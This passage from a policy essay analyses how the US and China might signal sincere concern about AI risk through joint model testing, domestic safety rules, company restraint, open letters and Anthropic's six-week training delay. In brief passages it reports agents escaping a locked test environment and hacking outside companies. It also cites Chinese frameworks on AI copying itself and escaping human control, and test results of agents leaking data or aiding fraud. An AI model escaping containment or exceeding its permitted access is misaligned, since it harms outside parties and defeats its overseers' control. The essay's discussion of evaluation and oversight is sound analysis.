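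*International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the most recent of these, which concerned AI agents, systems that plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led a group that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The group assembled about 1,500 tasks and tested the agents in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese. It ran two models on the tasks, used two others to judge the results, and had people check those judgments. A British-led group tested two more models on public collections of hacking problems and varied the settings to see what difference they made.

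The participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States attended the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, but UK AISI lists neither it nor China as a participant in the exercise. These are precedents for joint testing among governments on good terms, but rivals have not yet followed them.

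The exercise also shows why a rival cannot rely on a test score alone. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while another hardly changed. The models in the hacking tests ran into software faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The models acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. A government could make a model look weaker than it was by choosing unfavourable settings or stopping the test early. To learn much from a result, the rival would need to know the method and preferably help run the test.

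### Whether shared tests leak too much or mean too little

Some critics fear that shared testing would help a rival build better AI. Bucknall and colleagues take this concern seriously and think it is harder to cooperate on evaluations than on verification or common safety procedures.

Testers find a model's limits by using techniques that draw out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For example, telling a model to think step by step raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of cyberattacks may require a country to share sensitive information. Joint exercises can give foreign staff privileged access to models and testing systems, which they might tamper with.

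Governments can avoid many of these risks by choosing research topics carefully. Bucknall and colleagues suggest studying why tests give unreliable results, or testing models for false and biased content. Governments can also share the software that runs tests without sharing the most sensitive questions, and early experiments suggest that a secure system could keep test data private. The organisers of the July 2025 exercise took similar precautions by using public benchmarks, identifying the models only by letters, and focusing more on methods than on scores.

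The opposite objection is that shared testing is too easy to reveal a government's intentions. An expansionist has little to lose from running public tests on unnamed models, and it wants reliable AI as much as anyone. Suppose that 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of expansionists would join such an exercise. Joining would then raise a rival's trust from 0.5 to only 0.51.

Suppose a government is asked to let its rival test its strongest model for the ability to carry out attacks, and that 60 per cent of security seekers and 15 per cent of expansionists would agree. Agreeing would raise the rival's trust to 0.8. But this test would also give away the most information, and the rival's trust in the 40 per cent of security seekers who refused would fall to 0.32. Each of the two complaints therefore applies to a different test.

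Shared tests may do more to settle doubts about the risk of catastrophe than doubts about rivals' motives. In the July 2025 exercise, agents behaved safely only about 60 to 70 per cent of the time even for the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and data. But a government that had helped to produce such a result could not easily dismiss it as a foreign trick to slow its progress.

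If a finding like this made both governments take the danger more seriously, they would need less trust to hold back. But a joint test could also backfire by showing one government that the other's AI was much stronger than it had thought.

### Joint safety research as a first step

Bucknall and colleagues recommend that rivals begin with research on verification and on common procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting models from theft. Verification mostly confirms what the owner of a system already knows, so research on it is less likely to produce new capabilities. A dishonest partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

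Such research requires too little sacrifice to reveal much about either side's aims. It could still make more revealing acts possible, because neither government will rely on an inspection tool that only the other has examined. Brundage wants early trials with commercial AI and thinks militaries might one day test each other's systems. The model for these trials is the 1988 joint American and Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests.

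Rivals have also shared safety technology without trusting each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing the designs made both countries safer, but it was poor evidence of American motives, because an expansionist United States would also have wanted to prevent an accidental Soviet explosion.

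American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on the subject. Both countries were among the 30 that contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in May 2024. The report aimed to build a shared understanding of existing science, which required much less of the two governments than opening a model to each other's testers would.

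## Domestic AI safety rules as evidence of sincere concern

Governments regulate their own citizens and companies mostly for domestic reasons, but these rules also show foreign officials what a government cares about. If China or the United States imposed burdensome rules on its AI developers to prevent a catastrophe, the other might conclude that its rival took the danger seriously.

Foreign observers draw conclusions from domestic policy. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) studied how choices at home affect a leader's reputation for resolve. They note that Soviet officials were reportedly impressed when President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981. In their main survey experiment, a leader who had violently suppressed protests gained as much of a reputation for standing firm abroad as one who had fought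 in an earlier international crisis. In a second experiment, domestic choices again affected a leader's reputation, but no single choice mattered as much as a past crisis.

In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (American Political Science Review, 2026), Goldfien, Joseph and McManus then turned from resolve to trust. They argue that two states too suspicious to risk a concession to each other can still begin to build trust through what each does at home.

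### A first move that the rival cannot exploit

Their model has the same two periods as Kydd's, but the first choice may be domestic, such as whether to repress protesters or negotiate with them.

A domestic choice can reveal foreign aims only if the two are correlated, meaning that security seekers and expansionists tend to want different things at home. A speed limit, for example, doesn't reveal foreign aims because preferences about it are unrelated to them. In the model, a moderate correlation can be enough, though a stronger one makes the choice more informative.

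The other condition is independence, meaning how little a state's benefit from a choice depends on what its rival does. The benefit of a welfare reform hardly depends on any foreign government, while the benefit of cutting arms depends heavily on whether the rival cuts its own.

The article's illustrative payoffs show why independence matters. Each state gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A state that cooperates while its rival defects loses 0.9. A state that defects while its rival cooperates gets 1.5 if it is an expansionist and −0.1 if it is a security seeker. The table applies these payoffs to a security seeker that is certain its rival will defect in the first period.

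| Independence of the first choice | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully dependent on the rival) | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 1 (fully independent) | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Above 0.45, a security seeker cooperates even if it expects its rival to take advantage, because it wants the policy for its own sake. In general the threshold is

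*k* / (1 + *k* − *d*)

where *k* is the loss from cooperating alone and *d* is what a security seeker gets by cheating. An expansionist wants a different policy, so pretending costs it something. It also loses its best excuse, since it can no longer claim to have defected out of fear.

With these payoffs, when the first choice depends fully on the rival, the two types separate only if trust is between 0.30 and about 0.47. Once independence passes the threshold, the lower limit disappears, but the types still do not separate at high levels of trust, because an expansionist gains too much from hiding its aims until the second period.

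Independence also eases the Goldilocks problem of finding a first step of the right size. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus find that above the threshold, no first step is too large for a security seeker, so a government can begin with a sweeping reform.

Such a reform may not be enough to reassure a rival by itself, but it can make it easier for a later foreign gesture to do so. Suppose trust is 0.2, and 80 per cent of security seekers but only 30 per cent of expansionists would adopt a certain reform. Seeing it adopted raises trust to 0.4. With the payoffs used earlier for Kydd's game, a foreign gesture then separates the types if it is worth between 0.8 and 4 times the main issue. At trust of 0.2, the range would have been only 0.4 to 0.67 times.

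Reassurance does not require both states to cooperate from the start. One state may be so suspicious, and have such risky options, that it defects in the first period whatever its type. The second state can still earn the first's trust by cooperating, provided that the second state's choice is independent enough and it starts with moderate trust.

### Gorbachev's reforms and Park's crackdown

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus think that Soviet domestic reforms began to build trust before the INF Treaty, the signal Kydd puts first. In 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and Shultz later wrote that this had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. The Soviet Union issued 1,000 exit visas to Jews in 1986 and 80,000 in 1988. Under *glasnost*, a policy of openness, it moved closer to allowing free speech, and under *perestroika*, or restructuring,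 it legalised private enterprise.

Soviet leaders expected *glasnost* to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and neither benefit depended much on the West. They showed little fear that Western governments would exploit the reforms. The reforms also mattered to foreign policy, because the Cold War was partly a contest between political systems. Matlock thought Shevardnadze's changing attitude to human rights had done the most to persuade Shultz that the two countries had compatible goals. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst of the period said that after the political changes of late 1988, sceptics could no longer dismiss the reforms as rhetoric.

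The order of events supports the argument, since Sakharov returned from exile a year before the treaty. But reforms, arms talks and summits overlapped for most of 1986 to 1988, and it is hard to say what the reforms would have achieved if Gorbachev had kept his missiles. Weinberger saw the same reforms and never changed his mind. The article also relies on its authors' judgement of how independent each policy was, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it.

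South Korea in 1961 is an example of one-sided trust-building. After a military coup that May, American officials were unsure about its leader, Park Chung-hee, who had once had Communist ties. One intelligence estimate left open the possibility that he was a long-term Communist agent. The United States withheld recognition and aid while the new government suppressed communists and imposed economic reforms. By October the American ambassador reported that the regime offered "much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

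Park's policies were illiberal, but they reassured the democratic United States because it cared about whether he would side with it against communism. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus define a security seeker in this case as a government that shared the US goal of opposing communism. The case therefore shows a patron learning whether a client was on its side, which is easier than learning whether a rival power would exploit its own dominance.

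### What a rule on AI could reveal

AI rules vary greatly in how independent their payoff is of what rivals do. A government that wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens gains that control whatever other countries do. A government that caps the size of training runs may fall behind if its rival does not do the same. Rules on reporting accidents, protecting models from theft or keeping the ability to shut a system down are somewhere in between. They prevent some harm at home and slow developers only a little.

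Governments that use domestic AI rules to reassure rivals face a difficulty that Gorbachev did not face to the same degree. The rules a government can most safely adopt alone tend to reveal the least, because a government that is expansionist or dismisses the danger could adopt them just as easily. A rule that seriously slowed frontier development would reveal more, but it would expose a security-seeking government to the same risk that makes foreign signals hard to send. Its benefit would also depend on other countries more than it appears to, since a strict domestic law offers no protection from a system that escapes from a foreign laboratory.

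An expansionist government also has good reason to fear losing control of its AI, so a strict safety law is mainly evidence that a government takes the danger seriously, rather than that its aims are peaceful. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is worried about catastrophe, and the same chance that it is a security seeker, and sees no connection between the two. If 80 per cent of worried governments and 20 per cent of unworried ones would pass a certain law, its passage raises the chance that the government is worried to 80 per cent, but the chance that it is a security seeker stays at 50 per cent.

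Knowing that a government is worried about AI risk is useful, because even an expansionist may prefer joint restraint to a race if it is worried. But to learn about the government's aims, a rival would need to see it limit its own power, for instance by restricting what its army and intelligence services may do with AI. Patell and Guest propose measures of this kind for Congress, whereas the main AI safety rules in China and the United States apply to companies.

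### China's rules, from content to loss of control

China regulated generative AI early. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts that the government significantly revised its draft rules before they took effect on 15 August 2023. These Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content such as incitement to subvert state power, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, said it had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

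Registration is a real burden, and the regulator enforces it. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a much more powerful model and use it only internally without falling under them. The measures are good evidence that Beijing will burden its AI companies when it cares about something, and in this case it cared mainly about information.

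China's clearest official treatment of AI catastrophe is in a series of safety frameworks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first two. The 2024 framework, issued under the regulator's guidance, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked that principle to threats to human survival.

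A third edition came out in September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop faster than humans can foresee or control. The committee also describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

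The frameworks have had three editions in three years and become more specific about loss of control with each edition, which suggests that the officials and experts involved have thought about the danger. It is much less clear what they would give up to avoid it. The frameworks are guidance that developers can legally ignore, so a government that regarded loss of control as a distant possibility could have published the same text.

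Chinese regulators have begun to write more specific rules, though mostly on other subjects:

- In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. It promises better ethics guidelines and stronger risk monitoring, but it also promises support for AI research, data and computing power. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, points out that the article belongs to the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity.
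- In April 2026 five agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, in force from July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final version as softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children.
- In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. As the Straits Times article explains, developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over what an agent decides.

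The agent guidelines come closest to a rule against catastrophe, because they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. But they list it alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and any business that sells agents wants to be able to stop a faulty one. The guidelines cover how agents behave in use, so a developer could comply without slowing the training of its next model.

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers). According to AI Safety in China, another state-backed institution has expanded its tests to include frontier risks, and the main standards body has set up a working group on AI safety.

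The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. More than three years later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (November 2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI. An official of the state planning agency had just promised faster work on comprehensive legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

*Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) attributes growing calls for an AI law in China to a rise in technology-related lawsuits. AI Safety in China notes that leading legal scholars have covered extreme risks in their own proposals. Unlike a law covering only liability and copyright, a law that let regulators stop a dangerous training run would be stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe than anything China has adopted so far.

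The planning agency's other plans suggest that Beijing would tolerate little delay. At a briefing in July 2026, its spokesman promised to speed up work on an AI law but listed faster research on large models first among the agency's next steps, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. He said the aim was for AI to develop both quickly and steadily. He also reported that the country's computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. China's rules, whatever their effect on safety, have not prevented a rapid build-up.

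### American state laws and federal resistance

US state legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

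California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risks more directly than China's generative AI measures do, and many leading American developers are based in the state. But it requires no licence, sets no limit on training and lets each company write its own safety plan. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan and far less for the largest. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it provides no evidence of how Washington would use powerful AI.

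The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Under that agreement, starting in January 2027, developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and could face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

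A foreign government cannot learn much from California's or New York's AI laws about how seriously the US federal government takes the danger. Federal policy has often conflicted with state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for years. In December, however, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. He also asked advisers to draft a national law that would override state rules except those on child safety. Both governments have thus been more willing to protect children from AI than to restrain frontier developers.

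Chinese officials could read the December order as indifference to catastrophe, as a preference for one national standard over 50 state ones, or as fear of losing to China, since its stated rationale was that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. A frightened security seeker or an expansionist could have issued it, so it is weak evidence of American aims.

At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order began to build a classified process for evaluating AI models, focused on cyber threats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete. The process may make American networks safer, but an expansionist government would also want to know what its companies' models can do in a cyberattack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2026 are weaker evidence than either the order or the state laws,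 because they commit only their sponsors.

### How each side reads the other

Western analysts disagree about China's rules. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that China's system treats control of information as a core requirement in designing AI. On this view, a rule labelled "safety" may be meant mainly to protect the Communist Party. Reuters, in the report that the Straits Times carried, concludes that the Chinese authorities take the risk of AI escaping human control seriously enough to plan for it. Both readings can be right, since they rest largely on different documents.

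The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined how China came to found CnAISDA, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. International events such as the Bletchley Park summit then made the subject more respectable, and influential figures spent years positioning themselves to shape the new body. This history makes it unlikely that Beijing invented the concern for foreign audiences, though it does not show that the leadership would accept a large sacrifice for safety.

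AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* proposes judging China's seriousness by whether its developers keep their voluntary commitments. At a World Internet Conference, experts called for emergency measures such as halting the deployment of dangerous models, but the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* inferred that experts were still driving the discussion of frontier risks and that political leaders were not yet taking part. President Xi Jinping has since called for AI to remain under human control, which narrows the gap between experts and leaders, at least in words.

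In the model of Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, domestic policies are informative because governments choose them for their own benefit, so critics' objection that a rival's rules are self-serving is no reason to ignore them. A rule is evidence that a government fears catastrophe only if a government without that fear would have found it less useful. Such a government would have found censorship and child protection rules just as useful, and probably most cybersecurity rules too.

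A compulsory delay before training each new frontier model would be strong evidence that a government was worried about AI safety. Suppose the government is initially judged 50 per cent likely to be worried, and that 40 per cent of worried governments and 5 per cent of unworried ones would impose a delay. Imposing one would raise that likelihood to 89 per cent. Not imposing one would lower it only to 39 per cent, because even a worried government may be too afraid of its rival to act alone. American and Chinese analysts should therefore be slow to treat the absence of such a rule as proof of recklessness.

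Chinese officials have commented more pointedly on American models and companies than on American safety laws. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks as AI was becoming a key area of global competition (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Fear of American AI may thus be part of the reason for a Chinese safety rule, and a reader in Washington could easily mistake it for fear of China's own AI.

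The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to the Straits Times. If Chinese officials share that suspicion, they may discount an American safety law that Anthropic supports, even if it imposes real costs on American companies.

Both governments also divide authority over AI among many agencies. The Asia Society finds that no single American institution clearly controls how models are evaluated or whether they are released, and that China has a similar problem among its regulators, ministries and security services. A strict rule from one of these bodies may show only that it prevailed over the others in that case, and a rival would need to know whether it could do so again.

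## Reading a state's intentions when private firms build the AI

A rule from one agency may not represent a whole government, and a private company's decision is even further removed from state policy. In the signalling models, one actor has the motives, chooses the act and bears the consequences. In frontier AI, a rival worries about what a government wants, but a company usually decides how fast to train a model and whether to release it. The company may be seeking revenue or trying to prevent an accident, and neither goal reveals much about how its government would use a lead over other countries. The attribution problem is working out how much of a company's conduct reflects the state's choices.

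A rival can misjudge a state's intentions in two ways. It may mistake a company's race to build AI for state policy, and conclude that the government is expansionist when the government has only left the company alone. It may also mistake a company's restraint for the state's, and relax while the government gets the same capability from another supplier.

An invented example shows the possible consequences of each error. Suppose a rival starts with trust of 0.5. When a government decides its companies' pace, 80 per cent of security-seeking governments and 20 per cent of expansionist ones hold their companies back. When a company decides for itself, it holds back half the time, whatever its government wants.

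| Share of decisions the government makes | Trust after a company holds back | Trust after a company races |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50 per cent | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20 per cent | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose governments make only a fifth of these decisions, but the rival believes they make all of them. After a company races, the rival's trust falls to 0.20 instead of 0.44. In the stag hunt with a shared danger, *c*, of 1, restraint requires trust of a third, so the rival races when an accurate reading would have led it to hold back. After a company holds back, the rival's trust rises to 0.80 instead of 0.56. If there is no shared danger and the loss from restraining alone is 4, trust of 0.80 is just enough for restraint, so the rival holds back, a risk it would have refused at 0.56.

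### Why each side sees the other's companies as arms of the state

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go in the 2010s. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and saw what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities". DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, but it was working in Britain on a board game, so even very loose ties to Washington can apparently be enough for a rival to link a company to the American state.

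The ties have since become closer. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each.

American analysts draw similar conclusions about China. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and laboratories to share technology with the armed forces. AFPC's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26*, from a Washington think tank, argues that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires technology companies to cooperate with the military and the security services. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises a report by Daniel Remler, who sees the Communist Party's direct use of Chinese frontier systems as a growing threat to American security.

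Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is based in a heavily subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and that its presence in Beijing has fuelled online speculation about state support. Being based in a subsidised area is weak evidence that the state directs a company's research.

If a government can buy a powerful model or force a company to hand it over, its rivals have good reason to count that model as part of its strength. But they cannot infer from this whether the government ordered the model or how it would use it. A defence contract shows what Washington can obtain, and Article 7 shows what Beijing can demand, but neither shows whether the state is a security seeker.

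### When a company refuses and its government objects

CSET points out that public and private leaders can make a commitment more believable by sending compatible messages, but several signals sent at once can also contradict each other. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a clear case of contradiction. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging both companies to resist.

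Anthropic accepted a real penalty, so its refusal is good evidence of what the company wanted. A Chinese official interested in American intentions would learn more from the Pentagon's response, which suggests that the US military will not let a supplier limit how it uses AI. However, a military might object to such limits without planning to do what they forbid.

The episode also shows why restraint by one company does little to reassure a rival. A government that wants a capability needs just one willing supplier, so refusals would limit the state only if every leading company refused.

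### The employees' letter and the call to slow down

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter has 1,386 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's view that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress.

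Nobody who signed the letter promised to slow down, and the letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to do so alone. Most employees gave up little by signing, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Still, so many people at competing companies are unlikely to have signed for the sake of one company's commercial strategy, which makes the letter fair evidence that experts inside the industry take the danger seriously. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another reason to sign: to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge can help when security seekers race only because each fears what the other might do out of fear. But American employees' views are not evidence of what American officials believe.

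OpenAI had by then paused model training. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost any developer would stop after such an accident, so the pause reveals little about OpenAI's motives and even less about Washington's.

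In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal more specific by setting out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to doing alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and only governments can take the third.

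The US government did not offer that support. President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, the former "AI czar" who now co-chairs the President's science and technology council, told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than official approval.

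A foreign government hearing both messages should give more weight to the one from whoever controls the outcome it fears. Although Amodei can delay a model, he cannot promise how the US government will use the next one.

### How Beijing and Chinese experts responded

Amodei's September essay also sent contradictory signals. He acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He expected such measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Both an expansionist state and a security-seeking state afraid of being overtaken would want a wider lead.

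Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded in general terms, saying that fearmongering and confrontation will only disrupt global AI governance (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of slowing down.

Commentators were blunter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who argue that the companies and the officials who rebuffed them share the aim of containing China. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicts that "No company will actually slow down". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) adds that the companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares.

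This is the first of the two attribution errors, in a form that is hard to refute because if Chinese readers assume that the government and the companies are playing different parts in one strategy, even open disagreement between them becomes evidence of coordination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a more careful argument from Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute. Liu reasoned that if people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Companies that stress AI's strategic importance may therefore make it harder for others to believe that these companies are acting independently.

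It is less clear whether Chinese officials made the same error. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony, as if a chief executive's essay were government policy. The Associated Press instead links the ministry's criticism to accusations by American agencies that Chinese developers had copied capabilities from American models. If that is right, the ministry was responding to the American government rather than to the essay.

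Anthropic's earlier statements had already made a friendly reception unlikely. In May the company advised Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised it for not advocating dialogue. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the practical difficulty is working out what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

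### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

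The delay contradicts Ma's prediction that no company would slow down, but perhaps only narrowly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the announced six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

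Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgments concern different losses. A company that releases a model late can lose customers even if its research hardly slows, whereas a foreign government mainly cares about when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

Even the commercial loss may have been modest. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the announcement as a serious sacrifice.

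One company's pause also delays its country's most advanced AI by no more than the company's lead over the next domestic developer. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of its closest American competitor, a full six-week halt would delay the most advanced American AI by at most two weeks, because the competitor would then take the lead. If Anthropic were behind, its halt would cause no delay at all.

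*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the whole country lost six weeks, a six-month lead would shrink only to about four and a half months. In the earlier example of a three-month pause, an expansionist needed a four-month lead to dominate. It would still have that lead here, so it could accept the delay as easily as a security seeker could. It would also welcome better security and alignment for their own sake.

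Anthropic's other new commitment may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. In Quek's terms this is an instalment cost, because the company accepts another delay with every new frontier model. Lifland predicts that if the wait continued throughout AI's takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic could easily end the experiment, and it doesn't bind any other company.

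### Outside assessors inside the companies

A rival that doubts a company's claims of restraint may be more likely to trust someone who can check them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. These evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Lotz lists embedded evaluators among the voluntary safety practices that Anthropic had adopted by the end of November. Altman said in September that OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times.

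These arrangements would be riskier for a company that planned to break its promises than for one that meant to keep them, because assessors might expose it. Accepting them is therefore better evidence of a company's sincerity than an open letter. If the assessors published their findings, a foreign government could also learn whether a promised delay had taken place. It would have most reason to believe assessors who had already published findings that embarrassed their hosts.

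But assessors inside a company are poorly placed to judge the state's intentions. They examine the company's models and safety practices, so they cannot rule out a secret government project elsewhere. A suspicious official in Beijing might also doubt that American organisations would reveal anything that harmed American security. For a rival, their work is therefore more useful as a test of inspection methods than as evidence of Washington's aims.

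### What open-weight releases reveal about Beijing

Chinese companies have sent a very different signal by publishing the weights of their models, which lets anyone download, run and alter them. Most leading American companies keep their weights private. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai released open models that the bank JPMorgan judged close to the most advanced American models.

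At first sight, publishing a model's weights seems to be strong evidence against a bid for dominance. A state seeking to rule others through superior AI would want to keep its best models to itself, and nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. Published weights also benefit rivals. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks argues that a model with published weights is "not a Chinese model anymore", because American developers can run it on their own computers without sending data to China. The American companies Cursor and Thinking Machines have both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

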